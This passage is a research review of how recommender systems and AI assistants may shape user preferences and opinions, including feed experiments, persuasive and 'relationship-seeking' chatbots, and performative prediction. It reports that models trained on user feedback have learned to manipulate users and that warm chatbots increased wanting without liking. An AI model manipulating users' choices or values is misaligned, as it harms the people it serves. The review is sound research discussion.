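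The evidence that the newcomers' new opinions lasted is also indirect. The researchers didn't move them back to the chronological feed to check. Instead, they inferred persistence from the established users, who had been on the algorithmic feed for an unknown length of time. The data on followed accounts are even more limited, with only 556 people who began on the chronological feed.

It is harder to say whether these people came to want different things. Ranking crime above other issues is close to a preference, but a view about whether an investigation is lawful is a belief. Someone who reads more posts about crime may conclude there is more of it and rank it higher without changing what they ultimately care about. The University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) suggests that opinions on current issues may shift faster than deeper political identities,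 which would explain why partisanship didn't change. The shift appeared mainly among Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to test this reliably. If this pattern is real, it resembles the result with targeted ads, which strengthened leanings people already had.

### Why other experiments found nothing

The X experiment's results contrast with the best-known earlier evidence. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. Gauthier and colleagues write that the switch substantially changed the political content these users saw and made them use the platforms less, but had no detectable effect on their polarization or political attitudes. Related experiments showed users fewer posts from politically like-minded sources or fewer reshared posts. *Opinion dynamics* (2025),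 a review of research on how opinions spread, reports that neither change reduced polarization.

These results could be consistent with those from X if an algorithm's effects persist after it is switched off. The Meta experiments took something away from people who were already used to an algorithmic feed. The larger half of the X experiment did the same and also found no effect. Someone who had followed a partisan page years earlier because Facebook suggested it would still have seen its posts in 2020. If this explanation is right, the Meta results show that switching an algorithm off for a while does little, but they don't show what happened when people first encountered it. Gauthier and colleagues add that when people left Facebook entirely in a 2018 experiment, their political polarization fell. That makes sense if the effect comes through the accounts people follow, because leaving cuts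 those off too.

But other explanations fit about as well. X is an unusually political platform, and in 2023 its algorithm favoured one side. Facebook's algorithm may have pushed different users in different directions, or barely pushed them at all. The experiments also took place at different times, and by the 2020 election many voters had probably made up their minds. The results don't conflict on affective polarization or partisanship, since neither experiment found an effect on them. The most informative test would be to switch an algorithm on for Facebook users who had never had one, but such people must now be hard to find.

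Persistence is a weaker explanation for the null results from YouTube. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a site that looked like YouTube, with real videos. They altered YouTube's own recommendations so that some people had a balanced choice of what to watch next and others a politically slanted one. Across four experiments on two policy issues, with nearly 9,000 participants, the slanted recommendations had no detectable polarizing effect on people's attitudes. Because the experiments added a political slant rather than removing one, the accounts people already followed can't have hidden a change in what they saw.

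The most likely explanation is that the exposure was short. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects from long exposure or on small groups of vulnerable people, and that academic experiments can only detect effects above a certain size. They still argue that people who blame algorithms for polarization now bear the burden of proof. That seems fair for the popular claim that a few slanted recommendations radicalize ordinary viewers, but it is less convincing for a slow change that depends on people building up a list of accounts, as on X.

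A later experiment shows that feeds can influence even established users. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to alter the feeds of 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the 2024 US election. One version moved up posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion, another replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats, and another added news. Affective polarization fell by an average of about 0.03 standard deviations across all five versions. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties on a 100-point scale narrowed by about 1.5 points.

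That effect is small, but it helps explain why opinions might persist after an algorithm is turned off. The extension changed which posts people saw, including those from accounts they already followed. Switching to a chronological feed leaves those accounts in place, so opinions may persist because people keep seeing the same sources rather than because their minds are made up. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the ordinary feeds on their phones. The same algorithms might have a larger effect if a platform adopted them for everyone.

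None of these experiments can show what would happen if everyone's feed changed at once, because they changed the feeds of scattered individuals while everyone else kept posting as before. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) reports that chronological feeds consistently make political debate less segregated, an effect visible only in an analysis of the whole system. Finding no effect on individual attitudes therefore does not show that an algorithm leaves public debate unchanged.

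### Podcasts and films

Political opinions are an odd test case for preference learning, since most recommenders suggest entertainment. Taste may be easier to shift than political opinions because less depends on it. Platforms can also run much larger experiments.

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, by Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, describes one of the largest experiments. Over two weeks in 2019, 852,937 Spotify subscribers who had never played a podcast on the service saw a row of ten suggestions headed "Podcasts to Try". For some, a neural network picked the podcasts based on their music listening and demographic details. The others saw the most popular podcasts among people of their age, gender and country. The personalised row increased podcast streams per user by 29%.

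Personalised suggestions also narrowed what each person listened to. The researchers measured variety with Shannon entropy, which is zero if all of someone's listening falls into one category and rises as they spread it more evenly over more categories. Among people who played at least one podcast, entropy was about 11% lower with personalised suggestions, while the differences between listeners grew by about 6%. These changes would both happen if, for example, two people listened to comedy and news, and then one kept listening only to comedy and the other only to news.

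The personalised row attracted many more people to podcasts, so part of the fall in variety could have come from a change in who was listening. Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on people who would have listened either way, and got almost the same figure. But the pattern does not hold for all recommenders. Holtz and colleagues cite an earlier field experiment by Lee and Hosanagar in which individual variety held steady or rose while aggregate variety fell. *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) lists further conflicts among field studies.

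Two findings bear on whether tastes changed. Personalised suggestions also increased podcast streams from other parts of the app by about 10%, and those streams were slightly less varied. Holtz and colleagues take this as a sign that recommendations might affect preferences, but people may simply have found a programme on the home screen and returned to it later through search. The second finding is that the effects shrank quickly, and some vanished, once the experiment ended. If two weeks of suggestions had changed people's tastes, their listening would presumably have stayed different.

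Exposure was limited, though, because the row disappeared as soon as someone played or followed any podcast. The experiment provides little evidence about listeners who have had personalised suggestions every day for years.

MovieLens, a non-commercial site that recommends films but doesn't show them, allowed a more precise test because it can ask users what they expect to like. In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) took the 750 unseen films that the site rated highest for each user and divided them at random into three matched groups. The site recommended films from the first group. It asked users about films from the second group without recommending them, which reminded users that the films existed, and did neither with the third. The main analysis followed 1,006 users for up to six months.

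On the stricter of two measures of viewing, users watched about 1.2% of the films that the site neither asked about nor recommended, 1.4% of those it only asked about and 3.2% of those it recommended. In other versions of the comparison, recommending a film raised viewing by 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points more than only asking about it did, so recommendations did more than remind people of a film. Users were also more likely to open a recommended film's page, which had its trailer and synopsis.

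Recommendations hardly changed how much people expected to like a film. Before and after a recommendation, users predicted how they would rate the film and said how sure they were. On average, their predictions came no closer to the site's. Only the predictions of users who had been unsure moved closer, and by the study's estimates the effect on even the least certain users was about a twentieth of a star. The true effect may be larger, because anyone whose expectations rose enough to make them watch the film dropped out of the comparison. Still, most of the extra viewing seems to have happened without much change in what people thought they would enjoy.

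Aridor and colleagues also found that watching a film made people surer of what they would think of similar films, but a recommendation alone did not. This counts somewhat against the idea that recommending thrillers makes someone a thriller fan, although the test measured people's certainty, not how much they liked thrillers.

More recent data from the same site suggest that members still know a good deal about their own tastes. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined 551 cases in which a member predicted their rating of an unseen film and then rated it at least a day later. Members' predictions had a correlation of 0.69 with their eventual ratings, compared with 0.34 for the site's predictions and at most 0.59 for stronger recommenders that the researchers trained. Members could not have outperformed the site by this much if they had mostly been repeating its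 predictions.

Some members had rated a film years earlier, forgotten it and reported it as unseen. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.67 with those old ratings, which suggests that predictions don't match later ratings only because people feel obliged to give the stars they predicted. The members who answered were hardly typical, since 98.8% of the prompts went unanswered. Knowing one's own taste also doesn't show where it came from, and years of the site's suggestions may have shaped it for some members.

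### When people see the prediction

Most of the evidence so far is about exposure. People saw different posts, podcasts or films, and then thought or chose differently. This is not yet evidence that people adopt the categories a system uses to describe them. Nobody on X saw a label calling them conservative, and Spotify's listeners saw a row of podcasts rather than a profile calling them a "true crime" person. An algorithm with no categories would presumably have had the same effects if it had shown the same posts.

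Some film sites show a predicted rating next to a title, such as 4.5 stars, which is the system's estimate of how much the user will like the film. Researchers can show a false number instead and test whether people's own ratings move towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

*The Value of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2021), the plan for the MovieLens experiment, describes an early example. In 2003, Cosley and colleagues found that the predicted rating shown to users could raise or lower the ratings they gave to films they had already seen, even though they could judge those films from their own experience.

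Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013), in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, studied the effect in three laboratory experiments. In two of them, people rated television programmes immediately after watching. Their ratings shifted towards the rating the system showed them, and the effect was linear, so doubling the error in the prediction made the shift about twice as large. The size of the shift also depended on how reliable people thought the system was, so they were not simply drifting towards whatever number they saw. They seem to have treated the prediction as evidence about their own reaction, much as people did with the emotion sensors.

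People can give a programme four stars without spending anything, so a higher rating may not mean they valued it more. The amount they are willing to pay is a better guide. *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay* reports three experiments with digital songs. In the first, randomly assigned recommendations changed how much people were willing to pay, even after the researchers accounted for their existing preferences. The Carlson School of Management's *Shawn Curley*, a page about one of the anchoring researchers, puts the increase at 10–15% for each extra star. At that rate, someone would offer roughly 20–30% more for a song with five stars than for the same song with three.

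These experiments come closer than the others to showing that people adopt a system's measurements. But the number described a song or a programme, and people can move towards a number without caring about it. Value capture would require something like a user choosing a film with a high predicted rating over one they expect to enjoy more. The experiments also don't show how long the effect lasts. Someone who overrated a programme straight after watching it might not want to watch the next episode a week later.

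The consequences for preference learning are more certain. Suppose a viewer would have given a programme three stars, but sees a prediction of four and gives it three and a half. The system's error appears to be half a star when it was really a whole one, and the inflated rating goes into the data for the next round of training. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014) found that correcting ratings afterwards works poorly, most likely because the bias varies so much between users and items, and recommends preventing it when the ratings are collected. The simplest way would be to ask for the viewer's rating before showing the prediction.

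## Judging the evidence on AI assistants

Unlike a feed or a predicted rating, an AI assistant can influence people by answering their objections and building an argument from facts about them. They may then make a different decision, describe themselves differently for an hour, or come to hold different values. Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into layers, from passing wants through practical goals and identity to abstract values, and a change in one layer doesn't necessarily change the others. For example, an assistant may persuade a runner to try the canal without changing the reasons they run. Most experiments on assistants measure a decision or a self-description, and few repeat the measurement after the conversations have stopped.

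### Arguments built from a user's life

An assistant that stores facts about a user can tailor what it says or only how it says it. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, tested the two separately. They asked 240 Americans with stock market experience to rank three drug companies as long-term investments, using figures from real companies with the names removed. No ranking was clearly right. Each participant then discussed the companies with a chatbot, which argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance, regardless of the participant's own. Afterwards everyone ranked the companies again.

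For half the participants, the chatbot had a profile of their age, job, income, household, location and values, and instructions to tie every reply to some fact about their life. Separately, for half the participants, it matched its style to their personality, using exclamation marks and emojis with extraverts, for example. Every version used the same evidence and the same order of arguments.

The researchers measured movement towards the chatbot by adding up how many places each company was from its position in the chatbot's ranking, before and after any switch. If the chatbot argued for A, B, C and a participant had chosen B, A, C, then A and B were each one place out, and the distance was 2. A participant who then switched to A, B, C had moved 2 towards the chatbot. The largest possible distance was 4.

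When the chatbot used personal context, 59% of participants changed their ranking, compared with 35% when it did not. Average movement towards the chatbot's ranking rose from 0.98 to 1.48, or about one extra swap of neighbouring companies for every four people. Participants noticed the greater influence, rating it 5.20 on a seven-point scale, up from 4.46. But they did not find the chatbot detectably more correct, intelligent, likeable or trustworthy. Matching its style to their personality had no detectable effect on how they saw it, and no effect on their rankings that survived correction for the number of tests. Participants noticed the style matching much less than the personal context, so a stronger version might have had more effect.

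Another result makes the effect of context look smaller. Participants also rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they were to invest in each company. These ratings shifted towards the chatbot's top choice and away from its bottom one by 27.6 points with personal context and 27.4 without it. A slight change of mind can reverse the ranking of two nearly tied companies, which may be why context affected the rankings and not the ratings.

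The experiment therefore found a change in a hypothetical decision, made minutes after the conversation with the transcript still on the screen. Someone who wanted steady growth probably still wanted it but had changed their mind about which company offered it. Participants also did not adopt a category that the system had given them, because they had supplied the profile themselves and the chatbot used it to persuade them. But a system that treated the new rankings as preferences would be learning partly from its own arguments, and users' opinions of the assistant would not reveal the problem.

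### Values after a conversation

Rahman, Sadek and Desai's *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) looked for changes in values among 200 American adults, who read three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when one's partner likes the current one. After each dilemma, participants wrote advice and completed a questionnaire about their own values. Before advising on the second dilemma, three groups discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend anything or promote any value. A fourth group read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

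The questionnaire describes people with different priorities and asks respondents to rate how similar each one is to them, on a scale from 1 to 6. The researchers took the average for personal values, such as independence and achievement, and subtracted the average for social ones, such as security and concern for others. Compared with reading the summary, talking to an assistant raised this difference by 0.31 to 0.43 points. After the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the effect had shrunk almost to zero.

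The whole session typically took 29 minutes, so the assistants' effect on the values people reported lasted less than half an hour. A company that surveyed its users right after a chat would record a shift that would largely disappear by their next task. The experiment does not show whether daily conversations would keep renewing the shift.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, found a more durable effect, but their chatbot was instructed to persuade. Fifty-three people used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They discussed four of the cases with the persuasive chatbot and four with a neutral one. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if someone's rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. When it argued for strictness,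 the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. Ratings of the cases discussed with the neutral chatbot hardly changed.

The chatbot nearly always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, which makes its effect hard to isolate. People who give an unusually high or low rating tend to give a more moderate one next time even if nothing happens in between, and here that drift would look like persuasion. The neutral conversations are an imperfect check because they mixed high and low ratings, whose drifts would largely cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation, but choosing the direction of persuasion at random would have been more convincing.

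If the effect is real, it is a lasting change in people's judgments of cases they had discussed. The title's term, "moral values," is too broad for this result, because the chatbot had no consistent effect on how severely participants wanted to punish the same offenders, and the experiment did not test whether they judged new cases differently.

### Wanting and liking over a month

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, studied repeated use. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of a language model that ranged from cold and formal to "relationship-seeking", meaning it joked, professed feelings and showed a friend's interest in the user. The researchers set how relationship-seeking each version was by adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity, in larger or smaller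 amounts. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some discussed personal matters and others politics, and only some had a model that could access their earlier conversations.

Research on addiction distinguishes liking an experience from wanting more of it, and the trial measured both. Participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Over the month, people grew sadder about their conversations ending, and the increase was steeper with the warm versions. Most of the increase came in the last week, when everyone was about to lose daily access. Participants with a warm version also ended the month about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship. A separate trial of a single conversation found no such effect a month later.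 The warm versions had no detectable effect on emotional or social health.

On average, therefore, wanting and liking diverged. Kirk and colleagues also report that 23% of individual participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. That figure includes people who had the cold versions, and some people would show the pattern by chance. The randomised comparison gives a better estimate of warmth's effect, which was about one additional case for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one.

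This trial comes closest of these studies to showing an induced preference change, since the researchers assigned the versions at random and one kind left people wanting more AI companionship. But this was a stated intention at the end of a month of daily use, and it may have faded once the conversations stopped. The trial's one behavioural measure was whether people spent extra time saying goodbye to the model. Some 44% did, with no detectable overall difference between the warm and cold versions. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared daily use of the companion app Replika with word games. Its design is better suited to checking persistence, because the researchers invited participants to another survey four weeks after their final interview. Its surveys during the trial covered matters such as loneliness and the desire for social contact, which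 are not values in the sense of lasting principles.

Giving the model a memory of earlier conversations had no detectable effect on how much people liked it and mostly null effects on other outcomes. Personal facts did influence decisions in the stock-ranking experiment, but there the chatbot was instructed to use them to argue for a particular conclusion, whereas here it only had access to them. How an assistant uses its record of a user may matter more than whether it keeps one.

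The change in liking is a problem for preference learning even if no one's values changed. Developers often train assistants on ratings of single conversations, and in this trial such ratings overstated how engaging people would find a warm model after a month. A reward model trained on the first day's ratings would have favoured warmth more than the same people did by the end of the trial.

### Handing over moral judgments

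In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of lost autonomy in ordinary use by analysing 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic, which makes Claude. A Claude model classified the conversations, which protected users' privacy.

One of their categories was "value judgment distortion potential", which means that a user hands moral judgments to the assistant, so that its values could override the user's own. They graded it on four levels:

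| Level | What happens in the conversation |
|---|---|
| None | The assistant helps users work out their own values |
| Mild | Users occasionally ask its opinion but keep the final say |
| Moderate | Users regularly treat it as the judge of right and wrong, for example by asking whether they are a good person |
| Severe | Users systematically hand over moral judgment, for example by saying that they trust only its ethical guidance |

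Anthropic estimates that about one conversation in 2,100 reaches the severe level. In one typical pattern, users repeatedly asked whether they or their partner were in the wrong, and accepted the assistant's verdict that the partner was "toxic" or "manipulative". These frequencies are approximate. The researchers report that over 95% of the model's grades fell within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

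The grades also measure how often people handed a judgment to the assistant, not how often it displaced their values. The researchers searched separately for evidence of harm, such as expressions of regret, and found no cases involving value judgments in that week's conversations. This is little reassurance, because users would have had to express regret in the same conversation, and someone whose values had changed might feel none. A single transcript also can't show what the user believed a month earlier.

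Users seem to like these conversations. In a separate set of more than 500,000 that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average. People who come for validation may just rate generously when they get it. Still, developers who train on such ratings could reward the behaviour, and in some experiments models trained on user feedback have learned to manipulate users. Sharma and colleagues also tested a standard reward model on 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Selecting the replies it scored highest did little to change how common disempowering replies were.

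### What paid raters believe

Outsiders paid to compare a system's outputs have no relationship with the system and nothing to gain from its answers, but their comparisons can still depend on what they think it is capable of. Suppose a rater has to choose between a video of a self-driving car on a short road along a cliff and one of the same car on a longer, safer road. The short road is better only if the car will drive it perfectly. Two raters who care equally about speed and safety could disagree just because one trusts the car more.

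Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) tested this with simulated driving in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Some participants first watched the car drive well, others watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third group saw neither video. They all then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one. People who had seen the crash favoured caution more than those who had seen good driving. If one person were picked at random from each of these two groups, the person who saw the crash would be the more cautious one more often than the other person would, by 31 percentage points.

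The evidence is fairly thin. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video, and only 146 of 259 participants passed the quality checks. The researchers also analysed only the answers that people gave with extreme confidence, and the videos could have affected which answers those were.

Their explanation changes what the score in the Bradley–Terry formula stands for. The score of a clip becomes

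$$u(\text{clip}) = \sum_t A^{\text{belief}}(s_t, a_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$ and $a_t$ is the car's action. $A^{\text{belief}}$ is how much better that action is than the car's usual behaviour in that situation, assuming that the car goes on to drive as the rater expects. The usual model instead assumes that raters consider only what happens in the clip, or that they expect perfect driving afterwards.

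In a simulation on a small grid with cliffs, an agent that never slipped earned an average of 7.92 when the simulated rater knew this, but between 1.71 and 3.49 when the rater expected it to slip. But accurate beliefs were not always best, since an agent that moved at random 10% of the time did better with a rater who expected no mistakes.

A developer could therefore collect comparisons before and after a well-publicised crash, find that people had become more cautious, and wrongly conclude that their values had changed, when only their beliefs about the car had. The same mistake could happen as a chatbot improves and its raters come to trust it. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters a representative sample of the current system's behaviour, and warn that showing a selection of its best moments would manipulate the labels.

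### Profiles that users can read

None of this shows whether people adopt an assistant's description of them. The most direct test would be to show users the profile an assistant has written about them and then track their choices, but no published experiment appears to have done this. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) examines how users react to what a chatbot infers about them and what control they want over it. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025), a study of how personalisation changes the model's behaviour, participants opened ChatGPT's stored memories of them and said whether they planned to remove any. Objecting to a profile or planning to edit it shows what a user thinks of the profile, but not whether it influences their later choices.

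The advertising experiments suggest that a profile could affect how people see themselves if they think it fits them. An assistant's profile might be especially convincing because it can draw on months of personal conversation. To test this, researchers would have to randomly alter a trait in the profile, as the Apple Watch trial did with step counts. They could tell some runners that they care most about improving their pace and others that they care most about scenery, then see which routes the runners later chose without the assistant.

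## Checking whether the learned preference is partly the system's own effect

A system can correctly estimate what someone wants today and still be wrong about what they would want without its influence. This can happen even if training doesn't reward the system for influencing people. People only need to see its estimate, or options selected using that estimate, and respond.

### The running app in numbers

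This example uses invented numbers. Suppose that the value of a route to a runner is

$$\text{value} = w \times \text{pace} + 0.8 \times \text{scenery}$$

where $w$ is the weight that the runner puts on pace. If the app displayed nothing, $w$ would stay at 0.4, and scenery would matter twice as much as pace. But each month the app estimates $w$ from the runner's choices and displays the result, and the runner responds:

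$$w_{\text{next}} = 0.4 + 0.5 \times \text{displayed estimate}$$

Here 0.4 is the runner's baseline and 0.5 is the response coefficient, or how much the weight rises for each unit the app displays. We also assume that every estimate is exactly right.

In the first month, the app correctly estimates a weight of 0.4 and displays it. The weight then rises to 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.6. The app learns this from the runner's new choices and displays 0.6, which raises the weight to 0.7, and the next display raises it to 0.75. Each round covers half the remaining distance to 0.8, where the weight settles because displaying 0.8 produces a weight of 0.8. The app has estimated the weight correctly every month, but the runner now cares about pace twice as much as they would have without the app.

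By the Bradley–Terry formula, the chance that the runner chooses the faster of two routes that differ only by one unit of pace rises from 0.60 to 0.69. Pace also explains more of the variation in how much the runner values different routes. If pace and scenery vary independently and by the same amount, pace's share is $w^2/(w^2+0.8^2)$, which rises from 20% to 50%.

The app records pace but not scenery, and its predictions improve because the runner has become easier to describe by pace. On pairs of routes like the one above, the average training penalty falls from 0.67 to 0.62, although the method is no better than before. A developer who tested each month's model on choices kept out of training would see steady progress and might mistakenly credit a new algorithm.

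Laboratory experiments on television ratings also found a linear effect, which gives the straight-line response some support, but the response might not be linear when a weight guides someone's runs for months. The coefficient of 0.5 is there only to make the arithmetic easy.

### Performative prediction

Economists worried about predictions of this kind long before software learned preferences. *Performative Prediction*, a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), traces the problem to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change the economy it described and so could not be trusted. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that at least one forecast will still come true after publication if the outcome lies within a fixed range and responds to the forecast without sudden jumps; in the running app, that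 forecast is 0.8.

Grunberg and Modigliani also distinguished private predictions, which affect nothing, from public ones, which can affect the outcome. The app's estimate is private until the app displays it or uses it to suggest routes.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) brought the idea into machine learning with the paper that gave the survey its title. Ordinary training looks for the model with the lowest average error on data from a fixed source. They let the source depend on the model. If $\theta$ stands for a model's settings, $D(\theta)$ is the data that people produce once a company deploys that model, and $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the model's error on one item $z$ of those data. Two different models can then count as "best":

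$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\,\ell(z;\theta) \qquad\quad \theta_{\text{optimal}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

The first formula defines performative stability. A stable model fits the data that its own deployment produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model. The second formula defines performative optimality. It compares models by the error each would have after people had responded to it, so each model is tested on different data.

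The running app is stable at a weight of 0.8, but that weight does not predict choices best. If the app displayed 1.0 and predicted choices using that weight, the runner's real weight would become 0.9, so the app would overestimate it. Yet the app's average penalty would fall from 0.619 to 0.602, because a runner who cares more about pace makes more predictable choices. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example in which a coin's bias shifts towards the prediction, and the model with the lowest error exaggerates that bias. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to predict well, which are learning, or fitting people as they are, and steering, or moving them to where prediction is easier. Monthly retraining in the running app involves only learning, but it still doubles the weight.

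Retraining does not always settle. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges to a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is how far the data can move for each unit of change in the model, $\gamma$ is how sharply the error curves upwards around its lowest point, and $\beta$ limits how much a change in the data can alter the slope of the error. For squared error $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are equal, so the threshold is 1. They show what goes wrong beyond it with an example that has the same form as the running app, in which $\varepsilon$ is the response coefficient.

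With a coefficient of exactly 1, the runner's weight on pace would go 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6, rising by 0.4 every month without settling. With a coefficient of 1.5, it would go 0.4, 1.0, 1.9, 3.25, rising by more each month. No one's interest in pace grows forever, so the straight-line relationship would have to flatten at some point, but by then scenery might hardly matter to the runner.

Convergence is not much comfort either. Below the threshold the weight settles at

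$$w_{\text{stable}} = \frac{\text{baseline}}{1-\text{response coefficient}}$$

With a coefficient of 0.9, that value is 4.0, ten times the baseline. The theorem guarantees that the process will stop, but the stopping point may be far from where the runner began.

The coefficient can also be negative. Drivers avoid a road when an app predicts heavy traffic there, and some runners may dislike being told that they care about pace. With a coefficient of −0.5, the weight would settle at about 0.27, and the app would understate how much the runner originally cared about pace.

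An accuracy check would not reveal whether the system helped create the preference it learned. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, because the data it produces never contradict it. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) makes the stronger point that a predictor can shape outcomes even when no practical computation can tell its predictions from the real results.

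### Separating the baseline from the response

Once the running app has settled, its developers know that it displays 0.8 and that the runner's weight is 0.8. Many combinations of baseline and response fit those two facts perfectly:

| Baseline | Response coefficient | Weight while the app displays 0.8 | Weight with the display off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
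| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |

In the top row, the runner always cared this much about pace, and in the bottom row, the app created the whole preference. More months of the same data would not show which row is correct, since in every row the runner would keep choosing like someone with a weight of 0.8.

Adding more users doesn't solve the problem either. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) study outcomes that depend on both a person's characteristics and a prediction about that person. They prove that if the deployed model always gives the same prediction to people with the same recorded characteristics, its data alone isn't enough to determine the prediction's effect. Every 30-year-old runner with a certain history sees the same number, so the data contains no examples of how such runners respond to a different one. Randomly varying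 the number would provide that comparison, as would a sharp cut-off under further assumptions. For example, if the app called people "pace runners" above some score, those just above and just below that score would be nearly alike but would see different labels.

A simple but not always reliable check is to train a new model on the recorded predictions and the users' characteristics. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tried this on census data with simulated responses. When the predictions varied at random, or met one of their other conditions, the new model learned how people would respond to a different predictor. When no such condition held, it did worse at this than a model trained without the predictions.

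The mistake leads to wrong predictions when a company changes its system. In the simplest version of the model, the prediction error is the response coefficient times the change in what people see. Suppose the app's developers took 0.8 to be the runner's fixed weight and then redesigned the app to display 0.2. They would expect the weight to stay at 0.8, but it would fall to 0.5. Their error of 0.3 is the response coefficient, 0.5, times the change in the displayed weight, 0.6.

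The app's early history seems more promising. After a display of 0.4 the weight was 0.6, and after a display of 0.6 it was 0.7, so the weight rose by 0.1 when the display rose by 0.2. The ratio gives the correct coefficient, 0.5, but only if nothing else was changing. A runner training for a spring race might have gone through the same weights without ever looking at the display.

An average across users can also change because some of them leave. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) describes loops in which a system changes who uses it. For example, speech recognition that works badly for non-native speakers may drive them away, leaving even less of their speech to learn from. If half of the running app's users had a weight of 0.2 and half had 0.6, the average would be 0.4. If the users with a weight of 0.2 got bored and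 left, the average would rise to 0.6 even though no one's weight had changed.

The effect of deploying a system at all matters most here, and performative stability doesn't measure it. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) distinguishes this effect from that of retraining a system already in use, and notes that the framework of Perdomo and colleagues can't represent the deployment effect because it doesn't include the case without a system. When the app settles, another round of retraining has no effect, but the effect of having deployed it is 0.4. A team that checks only whether its latest update changed anything would miss the deployment effect.

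### Simulated tastes

The running app has one user and one changing weight. Simulations of recommenders follow many users and items over time, so they can show how different assumptions about taste would affect the data.

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated 100 users whose tastes never changed. In each round, every user chose one item, based on how much they expected to like it and how high it stood in the recommended list. The researchers trained some recommenders once, after 50 rounds. They trained others every round from the tenth onwards, using choices that earlier recommendations had influenced. They then compared the overlap in similar users' choices with the overlap under an ideal recommender that knew everyone's tastes.

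With a single round of training, users' choices became slightly more alike than under the ideal recommender, but the difference soon faded. With repeated training, their choices became more alike than their tastes justified, and the effect kept growing without making users better off. The users who benefited least from the recommendations tended to be those whose choices had converged most with a similar user's.

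Because tastes were fixed by design, this result shows that people's choices can grow more similar without any change in their preferences, if they pick from lists that reflect one another's past choices. It is not evidence that recommenders change what people want. Anyone who sees users' choices converge in a real log has to rule out this explanation before concluding that their preferences changed. Chaney and colleagues advise companies to at least record which recommender was running when a user made each choice.

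Barlacchi and colleagues simulated regularly retrained recommenders using real Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening records. At the end of the simulation, users who followed recommendations more often could have more varied consumption than those who followed them less. But when the rate of following was held constant, each person's consumption became less varied over time under every recommender. A company that only compared users at one point in time could therefore conclude that recommendations increase variety, even as each user's variety was falling.

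It is less clear that the recommenders caused the fall in variety. How often the simulated users followed recommendations mainly affected how varied their consumption was at the start, and had little effect on the later trend. Even when they chose for themselves, they drew largely on popular items and their own past purchases, which could narrow their choices without any recommender.

*Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) models how tastes change, including through the mere-exposure effect, in which people like things more because they have seen them before. In its simulations, recommenders that concentrated more on the items they scored highest got more engagement, and the gain was larger when the mere-exposure effect was stronger. A company that judged its recommender by engagement would count the whole gain as better matching, although part of it would come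 from liking that the recommender had created.

Samsun Knight, an economist at the University of Toronto, modelled listeners who enjoy a style of music more as they get used to it, then eventually tire of it. When someone skips an unfamiliar song, a platform can't tell whether the song is bad or the listener needs to hear more like it. Enthusiasm may likewise reflect a good song or a familiar style.

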